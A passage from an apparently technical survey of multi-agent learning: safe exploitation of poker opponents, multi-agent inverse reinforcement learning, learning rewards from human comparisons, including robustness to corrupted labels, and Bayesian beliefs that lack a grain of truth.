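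With the same formula and three frequencies to track, the agent would react to an opponent who played rock exactly half the time only after nearly 1,000 rounds. The interval for rock would then run from about 0.43 to 0.57, and the model would assign a probability of 43% to rock and about 28% to each of the other moves. HBA often identified an opponent within 20 rounds, but it had a list of types that included the opponent's true type.

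At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent updates the model and solves for a restricted response, using a trust level of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Before playing a candidate strategy, the agent searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply and calculates how much it would lose against that reply. This worst-case loss $B$ is the strategy's certificate. If $B$ exceeds a budget $\varepsilon$ set by the user, the agent discards the candidate and tries a lower trust level. If $B$ is within the budget, the agent can try up to two higher levels. If no candidate is within the budget, the agent returns to equilibrium play.

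More evidence therefore doesn't raise $p$ by a fixed formula. It narrows the intervals, which lets larger deviations into the model, and the trust can then climb over successive checks as long as the certificate allows. The guarantee is

$$V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge v_1^* - B \ge v_1^* - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_2$$

apart from a small numerical error in the estimate of the game's value $v_1^*$. It holds even if the model is wrong or the opponent knows the agent's strategy, because the calculation of $B$ doesn't use the model. But it limits the average loss per hand, not the loss over the match. With the budget of 0.15 chips that Li and Huang used in Leduc hold'em, an agent could lose 120 chips on average over 800 hands and still be within it. Safe exploitation wouldn't permit this.

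Li and Huang tested the method against 24 opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The table shows, in chips per hand, each method's average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match and the exploitability of the riskiest strategy it used.

| Method | Gain | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
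| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Full best response once test hands have proved profitable | 0.034 | not certified |

Li and Huang emphasise that their method gained 6.2 times as much as the last method in the table, which never moved to a full best response against any of the 12 opponents with slight deviations. The comparison with the coin toss is more informative because both methods estimated the opponent in the same way. The coin toss gained slightly more but was over 13 times as exploitable, which repeats the rock-paper-scissors result on a larger scale. Scheduling the trust gained little more than fixing it at 0.5. Its main advantage is that it enforces the budget, which a fixed trust of 0.7 would have exceeded by 65% in a smaller test.

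The certificate also held against opponents designed to break it. One opponent faked a weakness, then played a best response once the agent tried to exploit that weakness. Against it, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while a version with no budget lost 1.25. Across three games and 36,000 hands of such tests, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the 0.005 that Li and Huang allowed for numerical error.

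This caution means the agent often fails to exploit real weaknesses. It captured about 18% of the possible gain in the main test, and after 800 hands it had departed from equilibrium play against only 2 of the 12 opponents with small, widespread deviations. A version with a different kind of interval responded to 1 of them after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. The agent can also miss large mistakes if they are rare. In a bigger version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents blundered in a situation that seldom came up. A best response would have won at least 1.3 chips a hand from each, but the agent gained nothing in 800 hands because it saw too few examples.

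Calculating the certificate took 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, compared with 6.6 seconds for the response itself. But it requires searching the entire game, which isn't possible in full-scale poker. Li and Huang leave finding a reliable approximate certificate for that game to future work.

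## Inferring other agents' rewards from their behaviour

Li and Huang's poker agent counted its opponents' actions, and it would probably have to start counting again if the stakes or the number of players changed. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by estimating the opponents' rewards instead. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell write in *Computational Rationalization* (2011) that goals are often much simpler than the strategies they produce, so an observer may need less data to learn the goals.

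Suppose that the rock-heavy opponent does have a side bet, which adds a bonus to its reward whenever it plays rock. It follows a noisy best response, choosing each move with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is the move's expected reward and $\lambda$ sets how reliably it picks better moves. Against an agent that plays uniformly, every move has an expected reward of zero before the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a bonus of 0.69 makes rock twice as likely as either other move, because $\exp(0.69) \approx 2$. The opponent then plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each.

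An observer who has worked out the bonus can predict how the opponent will respond if the agent switches to always playing paper. The opponent's expected rewards become −0.31 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors, so it will play rock about 17% of the time, paper 22% and scissors 61%. A model based on past frequencies would still predict rock in half the rounds.

### Choosing a solution concept

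With a single agent, the observer looks for rewards that would make the agent's behaviour optimal or nearly so. With several agents, whether one agent's behaviour makes sense depends on what the others do. If the agent in the example had always played paper and the opponent had still chosen its moves 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, the same formula would imply a bonus of 1.69 for rock and a penalty of 1 for scissors.

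The observer also has to make an assumption about how well the players respond to each other. An observer who assumed exact best responses to uniform play would conclude from the opponent's mixed moves that there was no side bet. Game theorists call such an assumption a solution concept. Nash equilibrium is one example. Another is correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light may coordinate the players and nobody gains by disobeying it. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, say that the observer has to know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions don't reveal it.

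Treating the other agents as part of the environment is sometimes good enough. Lin and colleagues give the example of a stock market with many traders, whose individual actions largely cancel out. In a market dominated by a few large traders, each has to consider how the others will respond, and anyone trying to infer their goals has to take this into account.

Even with the right solution concept, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so each method also needs a way to choose among them.

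### Regret and maximum entropy

Waugh and colleagues studied games in which each player acts once. They assumed that a player's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel use, and that only the weights $w$ are unknown. Players don't have to behave optimally. The method measures their regret, which is the most that any player could gain on average by following a rule such as "whenever I would take the highway, take the back road instead". If $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of the joint choice $a$, and $f_i$ is a rule for changing player $i$'s action, the regret is

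$$R(\sigma, w) = \max_{i,\, f_i} \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(f_i(a_i), a_{-i} \mid w) - u_i(a \mid w)\big]$$

For example, suppose the back road takes 10 minutes longer than the highway but saves a litre of fuel. A driver who takes the highway regrets it only if they value a litre of fuel more than 10 minutes.

The observer doesn't know the true weights, so the method requires its prediction $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed behaviour $\tilde\sigma$ under any weights:

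$$R(\hat\sigma, w) \le R(\tilde\sigma, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

Waugh and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a set of linear constraints, which makes the problem practical to solve. Many predictions usually satisfy these constraints, so the method uses the one with maximum entropy (the most random), which avoids adding any pattern the constraints don't require. Solving the problem also produces an estimate of the weights.

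To predict behaviour in a new game with the same features, the method requires the new behaviour to have no more regret than the drivers had in the old game, with a small allowance for violations.

They tested this on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. The drivers mainly wanted to save time but also cared slightly about fuel. With 16 observations, the method predicted their behaviour almost as well as it ever would. Counting outcomes did better only after about 10,000 observations. The difference is plausible because the method needs only the average gain from each change of route, not the frequency of every outcome, and there are 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 ways for one driver to replace one route with another.

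Waugh and colleagues then changed the game. The table compares the method's prediction error with that of a logistic model that uses the same features. The error is measured by log-loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what the drivers did.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Computational rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
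| Fuel shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

A uniform guess would score about 6.8, and a prediction based on the true behaviour about 2.7. A table of past outcomes can't make these predictions, since it has no entry for a road that didn't exist when the outcomes were recorded. This is direct evidence that rewards can carry over to new settings, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated drivers played a correlated equilibrium, which suits a regret-based method, and the observer knew which features the drivers cared about.

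### Playing football with recovered rewards

In 2018, Lin and colleagues tested how much the solution concept matters in a longer game. Two players on a small grid try to carry or kick a ball into each other's goal. Each player has its own belief about how likely it is to score from each square, and these beliefs are the rewards to recover. Counting goals wouldn't reveal them, because a player may misjudge its own skill.

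The players followed an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which the ball changed hands in 60% of collisions. Given their complete policies, Lin and colleagues recovered the rewards under four assumptions:

- The players were in an adversarial equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which neither would be hurt if the other changed its strategy.
- The game was zero-sum.
- The players were in some Nash equilibrium, with each player's rewards inferred separately.
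- The other player was just part of the environment.

New agents then planned with the recovered rewards and played each other in games where the ball changed hands at different rates. The agent with the adversarial-equilibrium rewards played 5,000 rounds against each of the others and against an agent with the true rewards. The table shows the percentages of rounds that this agent won and lost when the rate was 40%. The columns differ in how much information about the rewards Lin and colleagues gave the method beforehand.

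| Opponent's rewards | Little prior knowledge | Knowing which rewards vary together | Also knowing where the goals are |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 / 32.4 | 20.4 / 25.5 | 25.3 / 24.8 |
| Zero-sum | 0 / 2.4 | 22.8 / 28.9 | 25.3 / 25.1 |
| Separate Nash | 0 / 0 | 27.1 / 0 | 24.9 / 0 |
| Single-agent | 0 / 0 | 25.1 / 0 | 25.8 / 0 |

The recovered rewards were as useful as the true ones when the most prior knowledge was available, but the agent never scored when the least was available. The most valuable prior knowledge was that rewards vary together, for example that a player's chance of scoring from a square is the same wherever the opponent stands.

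Lin and colleagues tried six versions of prior knowledge. Agents with the single-agent rewards scored under only one of them, and agents with the separate Nash rewards never scored. The separate Nash method favoured rewards with few non-zero entries and didn't use the same prior knowledge, which may explain much of its failure. The players were in a Nash equilibrium, so the result doesn't show that assuming one was a mistake.

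### Learning rewards with a discriminator

The football experiment required the players' complete policies, but an observer usually has only recordings of play. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduces a method that learns from recordings. The method has to be able to run the game, but it doesn't require the game's transition rule.

They also wanted to allow for mistakes, which an exact Nash equilibrium rules out. Bergerson (2021), in the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise judged Nash equilibrium a poor fit for human behaviour. In the quantal response equilibrium, an existing alternative, all players make noisy best responses to each other. But it is defined by equations that the policies must satisfy, so it gives no direct formula for how likely the recorded behaviour is under given rewards.

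Yu and colleagues imagine the players taking turns to revise their actions. Each chooses a new action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r_i(a_i, a_{-i}))$ while the others' actions stay fixed. After enough turns, the probabilities of the joint actions settle, and Yu and colleagues assume that the recorded experts act according to them. In games with several steps, long-run value replaces the immediate reward $r_i$.

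The settled probabilities have no simple formula either, but there is one for the probability of each player's action given the others' actions. Multiplying these conditional probabilities together approximates the settled ones, and this approximation leads to the right answer with enough data, provided the experts behave as assumed.

The method trains a policy $q_i$ to imitate each expert, along with a discriminator that estimates the probability that an action came from the expert:

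$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}$$

In the side-bet example, the expert plays rock half the time. If the learned policy plays it a third of the time, the correct discriminator output for rock is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6. As the policy improves, the output approaches 0.5 for every move, because the expert and the imitator become indistinguishable. This leaves no useful reward signal in MA-GAIL, an earlier method, but here $f_i$ still contains one. In this one-step example, ignoring the other player's move, $f_i$ settles at $\log 0.5$ for rock and $\log 0.25$ for paper, a difference of 0.69, which is the size of the side bet.

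In longer games, $f_i$ reflects an action's later consequences as well as its immediate reward. Yu and colleagues separate the two by writing

$$f_i(s,a,s') = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

where $g_i$ estimates the reward and $h_i$ is a shaping term that can absorb the value of being in each state. Shaping changes the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. For example, paying a footballer for each step towards the goal and charging the same for each step back makes no difference over a round trip. Without $h_i$, such payments could end up in the estimated reward.

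Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policies in the game and record what happens.
2. Draw samples from these recordings and from the experts' recordings.
3. For each agent, adjust $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that the discriminator separates the two sets of samples better.
4. Improve each agent's policy by reinforcement learning, using either $g_i$ or $\log D_i - \log(1 - D_i)$ as its reward.

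The 2019 tests used 200 recorded games of 50 steps each, played by agents trained on the true rewards. In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks, the experts scored −43.2, the new method −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random play −391.3. In a communication task, the new method and MA-GAIL both came within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. In the third task, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to work out the target and block it. The recovered rewards in this task had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the rewards would predict behaviour under new rules.

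### Guarantees and access to the game

Adversarial training can fail to settle on an answer. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, asked when an observer can be sure of finding rewards that explain the observed play. They start from an observed Nash equilibrium $x^\dagger$ and look for reward parameters $\theta$ that leave nobody with a profitable change of strategy:

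$$\min_\theta \max_y \sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x^\dagger_{-i}; \theta) - u_i(x^\dagger; \theta)\big]$$

The inner step finds the best change of strategy $y_i$ for each player on its own, and the outer step adjusts the rewards to make those changes less profitable. If the resulting gain is zero, the observed strategies are an equilibrium under those rewards.

The guarantee on the inferred rewards depends on what the observer knows about the game and can compute. In the easiest case, the observer knows the equilibrium strategies and can calculate exact payoffs and their gradients for any strategies. If the payoffs are also well behaved, as they can be in one-step games with finitely many actions, simple gradient steps will find rewards under which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$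 takes about four times as many. Inferring rewards from a known equilibrium can therefore be easy even in games where computing an equilibrium is hard.

For Markov games, Goktas and colleagues assume a simulator that returns rewards, transition probabilities and their gradients. The observer must still know the equilibrium policies. The method again finds suitable rewards in polynomial time under further conditions, but the bound on the number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. Halving the error $\varepsilon$ could take about 1,000 times as many steps, so the guarantee may have little practical use when high accuracy matters.

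An observer with only recordings of play has to find the equilibrium policies as well as the rewards. In this case, Goktas and colleagues guarantee only a local solution, one that small adjustments won't improve. They don't promise to recover the true rewards in any of these cases. In the earlier driving example, any weights that value a litre of fuel at no more than 10 minutes would explain why the driver takes the highway.

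Goktas and colleagues report that their method successfully inferred how much buyers valued goods in simulated markets. It also predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The second result is encouraging because it uses real data, but a good price forecast doesn't show that the inferred payoffs are correct.

### Averaging over the other agents

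*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) avoids the contest between policy and discriminator. Its method, MAMQL, learns the value of each agent's actions averaged over what the others tend to do:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Each agent then makes a noisy best response to these averages. With the others' policies held fixed, this is a single-agent problem, so Haynam and colleagues can adapt IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that adjusts the action values directly until they explain the expert's choices. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value gives the action's average immediate reward. A separate network then learns how that reward depends on the other agents' actions.

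MAMQL was tested in three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, or more valuable purple gems, which they can take only if each stands on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In Highway, four cars must cross a junction without colliding. The baselines were behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring rewards; Yu and colleagues' adversarial method; and two versions of IQ-Learn, one that trained each agent separately and one that included all the agents' actions in each agent's value function. The table shows average rewards, which are per agent for Gems.

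| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, separate agents | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Adversarial method | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL earned nearly as much as the experts in two environments but only about half as much in Overcooked. In Gems, agents trained with the joint-action version of IQ-Learn pursued only purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up gems of their own colours on the way. MAMQL needed 4,000 to 13,000 games to reach a good policy, while the joint-action version needed 31,000 to 45,000. MAMQL also estimated the true rewards more accurately than the other multi-agent methods.

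The adversarial method did worse than simply copying the experts in Gems and Highway, although it had come close to expert scores in its original 2019 tests. The newer environments may suit it less well, and Haynam and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so another implementation might do better. They tested every method in the environment where the experts had played, which measures imitation rather than prediction under new rules. The experts were trained programs, and Haynam and colleagues caution that people have biases that a noisy best response can't represent.

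## Learning rewards for several agents from human comparisons

Researchers can fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two recordings shows better behaviour. This is useful for the many tasks where nobody can supply what inverse reinforcement learning needs, which is recordings of agents that already perform well. For example, no driver can demonstrate how forty self-driving taxis should share a city, but a traffic engineer who watches two recordings of the fleet can often say which one went better.

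### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers usually assume that people judge according to a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be two recordings of joint play, and let $R_i(\tau)$ be the total reward of agent $i$ in the first. The probability that a judge prefers $\tau$ on behalf of agent $i$ is

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \frac{\exp R_i(\tau)}{\exp R_i(\tau) + \exp R_i(\tau')}, \qquad R_i(\tau) = \sum_h r_i(s_h, a_h)$$

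If the totals are equal, the judge chooses each recording with probability 50%. A 1-point advantage raises the probability of choosing the recording with the higher total to 73%, and a 3-point advantage raises it to 95%. This is the noisy best response from the side-bet example with $\lambda = 1$, except that the judge chooses between recordings instead of moves.

To fit a reward model, the designer minimises

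$$\mathcal{L}(r_i) = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred recording} \succ_i \text{other recording})$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the model gave the preferred recording a 73% chance of being preferred, and 1.31 if the model gave it a 27% chance. The loss depends only on the difference in total reward between the two recordings, so adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the loss when the recordings are equally long.

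The full procedure repeats four steps: the agents play, judges compare pairs of short segments from the recordings, the reward model learns from the judges' answers, and the agents train on the learned reward. New policies reach situations that no judge has seen, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable and agents may learn to exploit its errors, so the designer has to keep collecting comparisons. Offline methods instead use a fixed set of recordings and labels.

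### Whose actions earned the label

Suppose a judge compares two recordings of a pair of cooks. In the first, one cook delivers three soups while the other wanders about. In the second, both cooks work but get in each other's way and deliver only two. The judge prefers the first recording. A reward model that rewards deliveries fits this preference, but so does one that rewards the second cook for wandering. Further comparisons can distinguish these models only if some recordings show the second cook wandering while the pair delivers few soups, or the pair delivering many soups while both cooks work.

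*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure. Expert teams often share a habit from the first step, such as a particular signal, and a reward model can learn to recognise experts by that habit rather than by what makes their play good.

### Which play the data has to cover

Even when each agent has its own labels, recordings of good play may not be enough to tell whether the agents are at an equilibrium. That depends on what would happen if one agent acted differently, which the recordings may never show.

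Zhang and colleagues prove this with two games. In both, two players each choose A or B. Player 1 wants a high payoff and player 2 wants a low one.

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoff in game X | Payoff in game Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 |
| B, A | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two players each choose A or B. In game X, each player does better by choosing A whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A. In game Y, each does better by choosing B, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose B. If the data covers only the two outcomes in which the players choose the same action, and judges find those outcomes equally good in both games, then no number of comparisons can distinguish the games or constrain the rewards for the other two outcomes.

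A method that picks A for both players is right in game X, but in game Y each player could gain 0.5 by switching. If both players choose at random, each could gain 0.25 in either game. For any pair of policies, the players' possible gains across the two games add up to 1, so no method can guarantee a combined gain below 0.5.

With a single agent, data that covers the best policy is enough, because the agent can assume that anything missing from the data is bad and avoid it. This pessimism doesn't work with two opposing players, because assuming that a missing outcome is bad for one player means assuming that it is good for the other.

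Zhang and colleagues show that data covering only the equilibrium is not enough in general, but data that also covers every deviation by a single agent is enough. To confirm that both players should choose A, the data must include (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), but need not include (B, B). In a one-step game with ten agents and five actions each, an equilibrium in which no agent randomises has only 40 such deviations, out of nearly 10 million possible outcomes.

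The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The method behind it chooses the policies

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i \Big[\,\overline{V}_i(\text{best response to } \pi_{-i}) - \underline{V}_i(\pi)\Big]$$

where $\overline V_i$ is an optimistic estimate and $\underline V_i$ a pessimistic one. A policy therefore scores badly if some deviation from it might pay, even when there is no evidence that it would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation isn't computationally efficient, so they tested a simpler system.

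### Varied data in practice

A label applies to a whole recording, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same whether the reward arrives steadily or in one lump at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that the fitted rewards were often lumpy, which makes them hard to learn from. Their remedy adds a smoothing term to the loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \lVert r(s_h, a_h) - r(s_{h+1}, a_{h+1}) \rVert^2\right]$$

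They also fit a policy $\pi_b$ that imitates the recordings and add $\beta \log \pi_b(s,a)$ to each step's reward. Agents then lose reward for actions that are rare in the data, where the reward model is least reliable.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true scores. They kept the number of recordings constant and varied who played in them: teams of experts, experts with one weaker partner, teams of weaker players, and teams that moved at random. The table shows the scores in Reference, where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, and in the soup-making game Overcooked.

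| Experts : one weaker partner : all weaker : random | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

Expert data alone gave the worst results in both Overcooked and Reference. The reward model learns little from comparing one excellent game with another. In Overcooked, replacing some expert games with games that had one weaker partner raised the score from 35 to 222. With a different training algorithm, it rose from 50 to 215. In Reference, adding random play was enough to improve the results. All four data mixtures scored about −21 in a simpler game of covering landmarks, and in a game of tag the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

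These results only loosely support the theorem. The learning agents in each game shared a goal, and Zhang and colleagues measured the team's score, not what an agent could gain by deviating. The penalty for rare actions had a clearer effect. Without it, the Overcooked team scored zero even with the most varied data. Smoothing helped in Reference and the landmark game but not in Overcooked or tag.

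### Training policies without a separate reward model

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, argue that fitting a reward first and training policies afterwards takes many comparisons, and that a mismatch between the two stages can harm the policies. Their method, for teams with one shared reward, fits the value of the team's actions directly to the comparison labels.

Suppose the team maximises its reward minus a charge for straying from the recorded behaviour $\mu$. As in IQ-Learn, the reward then follows from the action values $Q$:

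$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Bui and colleagues substitute the right-hand side of the first equation for $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, then fit $Q$ to the labels. They compute $Q$ as a weighted sum of the individual agents' values, with learned weights. Each agent then learns to copy its own recorded actions, each weighted by $\exp((Q - V)/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, an action gets a weight of about 2 if the value $Q$ of the team's joint action was 0.69 higher than $V$.

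Every agent gets the same weight for a given joint action, so a wandering cook gets credit whenever the other cook delivers. Separating the agents' credit requires many recordings in which the same action appears alongside different actions by teammates.

Bui and colleagues found no human-labelled data for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they generated their own labels for pairs of recordings. One set was rule-based and always marked the recording from the better team as preferred. For the other set, GPT-4o compared the recordings. They used 2,000 pairs for each of 19 StarCraft battles. The table shows win rates with the rule-based labels, averaged over the battles.

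| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1% |
| The same with equal weights for all agents | 32.5% |
| Copying the preferred recordings | 25.8% |
| Fitting a reward, then training policies | 24.4% |

O-MAPL beat the two-stage method in all 19 battles. Most of the gain seems to come from dropping the separate reward model, since the version with equal weights also drops it. However, the two-stage method also trained its policies with a different algorithm. The advantage of learned weights is less certain, because the reported spread within most battles is around 20 percentage points.

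GPT-4o's labels raised O-MAPL's average to 38.5%. The rule may simply produce poor labels, since it ranks a strong team's bad game above a weaker team's good one.

### A teacher for each agent

O-MAPL still relies on one label for the whole team. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, doubt that people can give such labels reliably when the agents have different roles, because a judge would have to weigh up attackers, defenders and support players all at once. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own teacher, who compares segments by how well that agent did its job and helped the others. The method fits a Bradley-Terry reward $\hat r_i$ for each agent and trains the team on the sum:

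$$\hat r(s,a) = \sum_i \hat r_i(s,a)$$

A sum can overrule a teacher. One of Mu and colleagues' tests simulates a phone factory, where separate agents control the speed of component mounting, assembly and testing. Suppose the mounting agent speeds up and its own reward rises by 3, but phones pile up at assembly and the other agents' rewards fall by 4. The sum falls by 1, so training would discourage a change that the mounting agent's teacher preferred. To make this less likely, MAGPIE adds a penalty whenever teacher $i$ prefers segment $\sigma'$ to $\sigma$ but the summed reward $\hat R$ ranks them the other way round:

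$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry},\,i} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \hat R(\sigma) - \hat R(\sigma')\big)$$

Mu and colleagues prove that policies which maximise the sum of the learned rewards form a Nash equilibrium under the team's true reward, if the learned rewards match the teachers' preferences perfectly. The proof also assumes that a change preferred by one teacher never lowers the other agents' rewards by more than it raises the reward of that teacher's agent, and that each teacher prefers exactly those changes that raise the team's true reward. The last assumption largely defeats the method's aim of sparing teachers from judging joint play, because they must do so to tell whether one agent's change helps the whole team.

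The agents' rewards also need a common scale before they can be added. If one teacher is more consistent than another, the Bradley-Terry fit gives that teacher's agent larger rewards, which count for more in the sum. Mu and colleagues assume the same scale for every agent in their analysis of finite data. They show that if each learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, no agent can gain more than $2n\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating. With three agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 allows a gain of up to 0.6.

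In three small cooperative games and the phone factory, MAGPIE performed nearly as well as a team trained on the true reward, though it learned slightly more slowly in the landmark game. The teachers were simple rules, which in the landmark game scored distance and collisions, much as the true reward does. Real teachers would probably know less about the true reward.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that use a single label for the team, but Mu and colleagues gave those methods a random label whenever the agents' preferences conflicted. The random labels were meant to imitate an overloaded human judge, and nobody measured how often real judges fail this way. Removing the penalty term barely changed the results, apart from slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues attributed the small effect to their rules, which already took the team's goal into account.

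### Corrupted comparisons

Labels may also be wrong on purpose, because a hacker altered them or labellers misreported to get agents that suit them. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and rewrite a fraction $\epsilon$ of it, recordings as well as labels.

Their method fits each agent's reward with a trimmed version of the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves out the comparisons that fit worst. It then accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the rewards and, like Zhang and colleagues' method, searches for policies from which no agent could gain much by deviating.

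The damage an attacker can do depends on what the honest data covers. If it covers every kind of play, the bound on the agents' total gain from deviating grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. If it covers only an equilibrium and the deviations from it by a single agent, the bound grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$, so reducing corruption from 4% to 1% would halve this part of the bound instead of quartering it. Thin coverage makes an attack easier because, if only 1% of the comparisons involve a particular deviation, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can rewrite all of them.

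The bound for full coverage also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the game and exceeds 22,000 at ten steps, so it gives only a weak guarantee for long games. The other bound grows more slowly with length.

Both methods have to evaluate every possible joint policy, which is impractical. Nika and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser version of correlated equilibrium in which no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the shared signal. This method keeps the $\sqrt\epsilon$ rate, but the designer has to specify how much of the data might be corrupt, and the guarantees require the same linear structure as Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, so it isn't clear how much corruption the method could withstand in practice.

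## When the other agent fits none of the hypotheses

Nika and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the true rewards have a form that the designer specified in advance. Methods that keep beliefs about other agents' strategies depend on a similar assumption. HBA, for example, divides its belief among the types on its list, so it can't assign any probability to a type that isn't listed, whatever the evidence.

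### A grain of truth

HBA's guarantee of correct predictions rests on Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem's conditions. The players repeat the same game forever and see one another's moves. Each player knows its own payoffs, has a belief about how the others will play, and plays a best response to that belief. The belief must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in actual play. It does so if the player's prior gives any positive weight, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others are actually using.

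Players who meet these conditions learn to predict one another, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

A short calculation shows why a small weight is enough. Let $w$ be the prior weight on the others' true strategies, $P(h)$ the true probability of a history $h$, and $\hat P(h)$ the probability that the learner gave it in advance. The learner's prediction is a weighted average that includes the truth, so

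$$\hat P(h) \ge w\,P(h)$$

Bad predictions lower the ratio of $\hat P(h)$ to $P(h)$ on average, but the ratio can never fall below $w$. If we measure the error in each round as the logarithm of the ratio of the move's true probability to the learner's probability for it, the expected errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the game lasts. When $w$ is 1%, the limit is about 4.6.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can happen without the grain of truth. Suppose a learner has only the rock-heavy and paper-heavy types on its list and believes in them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example. It plays paper and expects to earn 0.20 a round. The opponent now plays scissors every time. Both types give scissors a probability of 0.25, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief where it was:

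$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.25} = 0.8$$

The learner plays paper forever, expecting a payoff of 0.20 each round but losing a full point. If it had assigned a prior probability of 1% to a player who always chooses scissors, the odds of that type would have quadrupled each time the opponent played scissors, and the learner would have switched to rock after two rounds.

Under either of the two types on the list, ten scissors in a row has a probability of $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million. The posterior doesn't reflect this because it only compares the types with each other. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) points out that even near-certainty about one type means only that the alternatives fit worse.

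### Lists that leave out their own best responses

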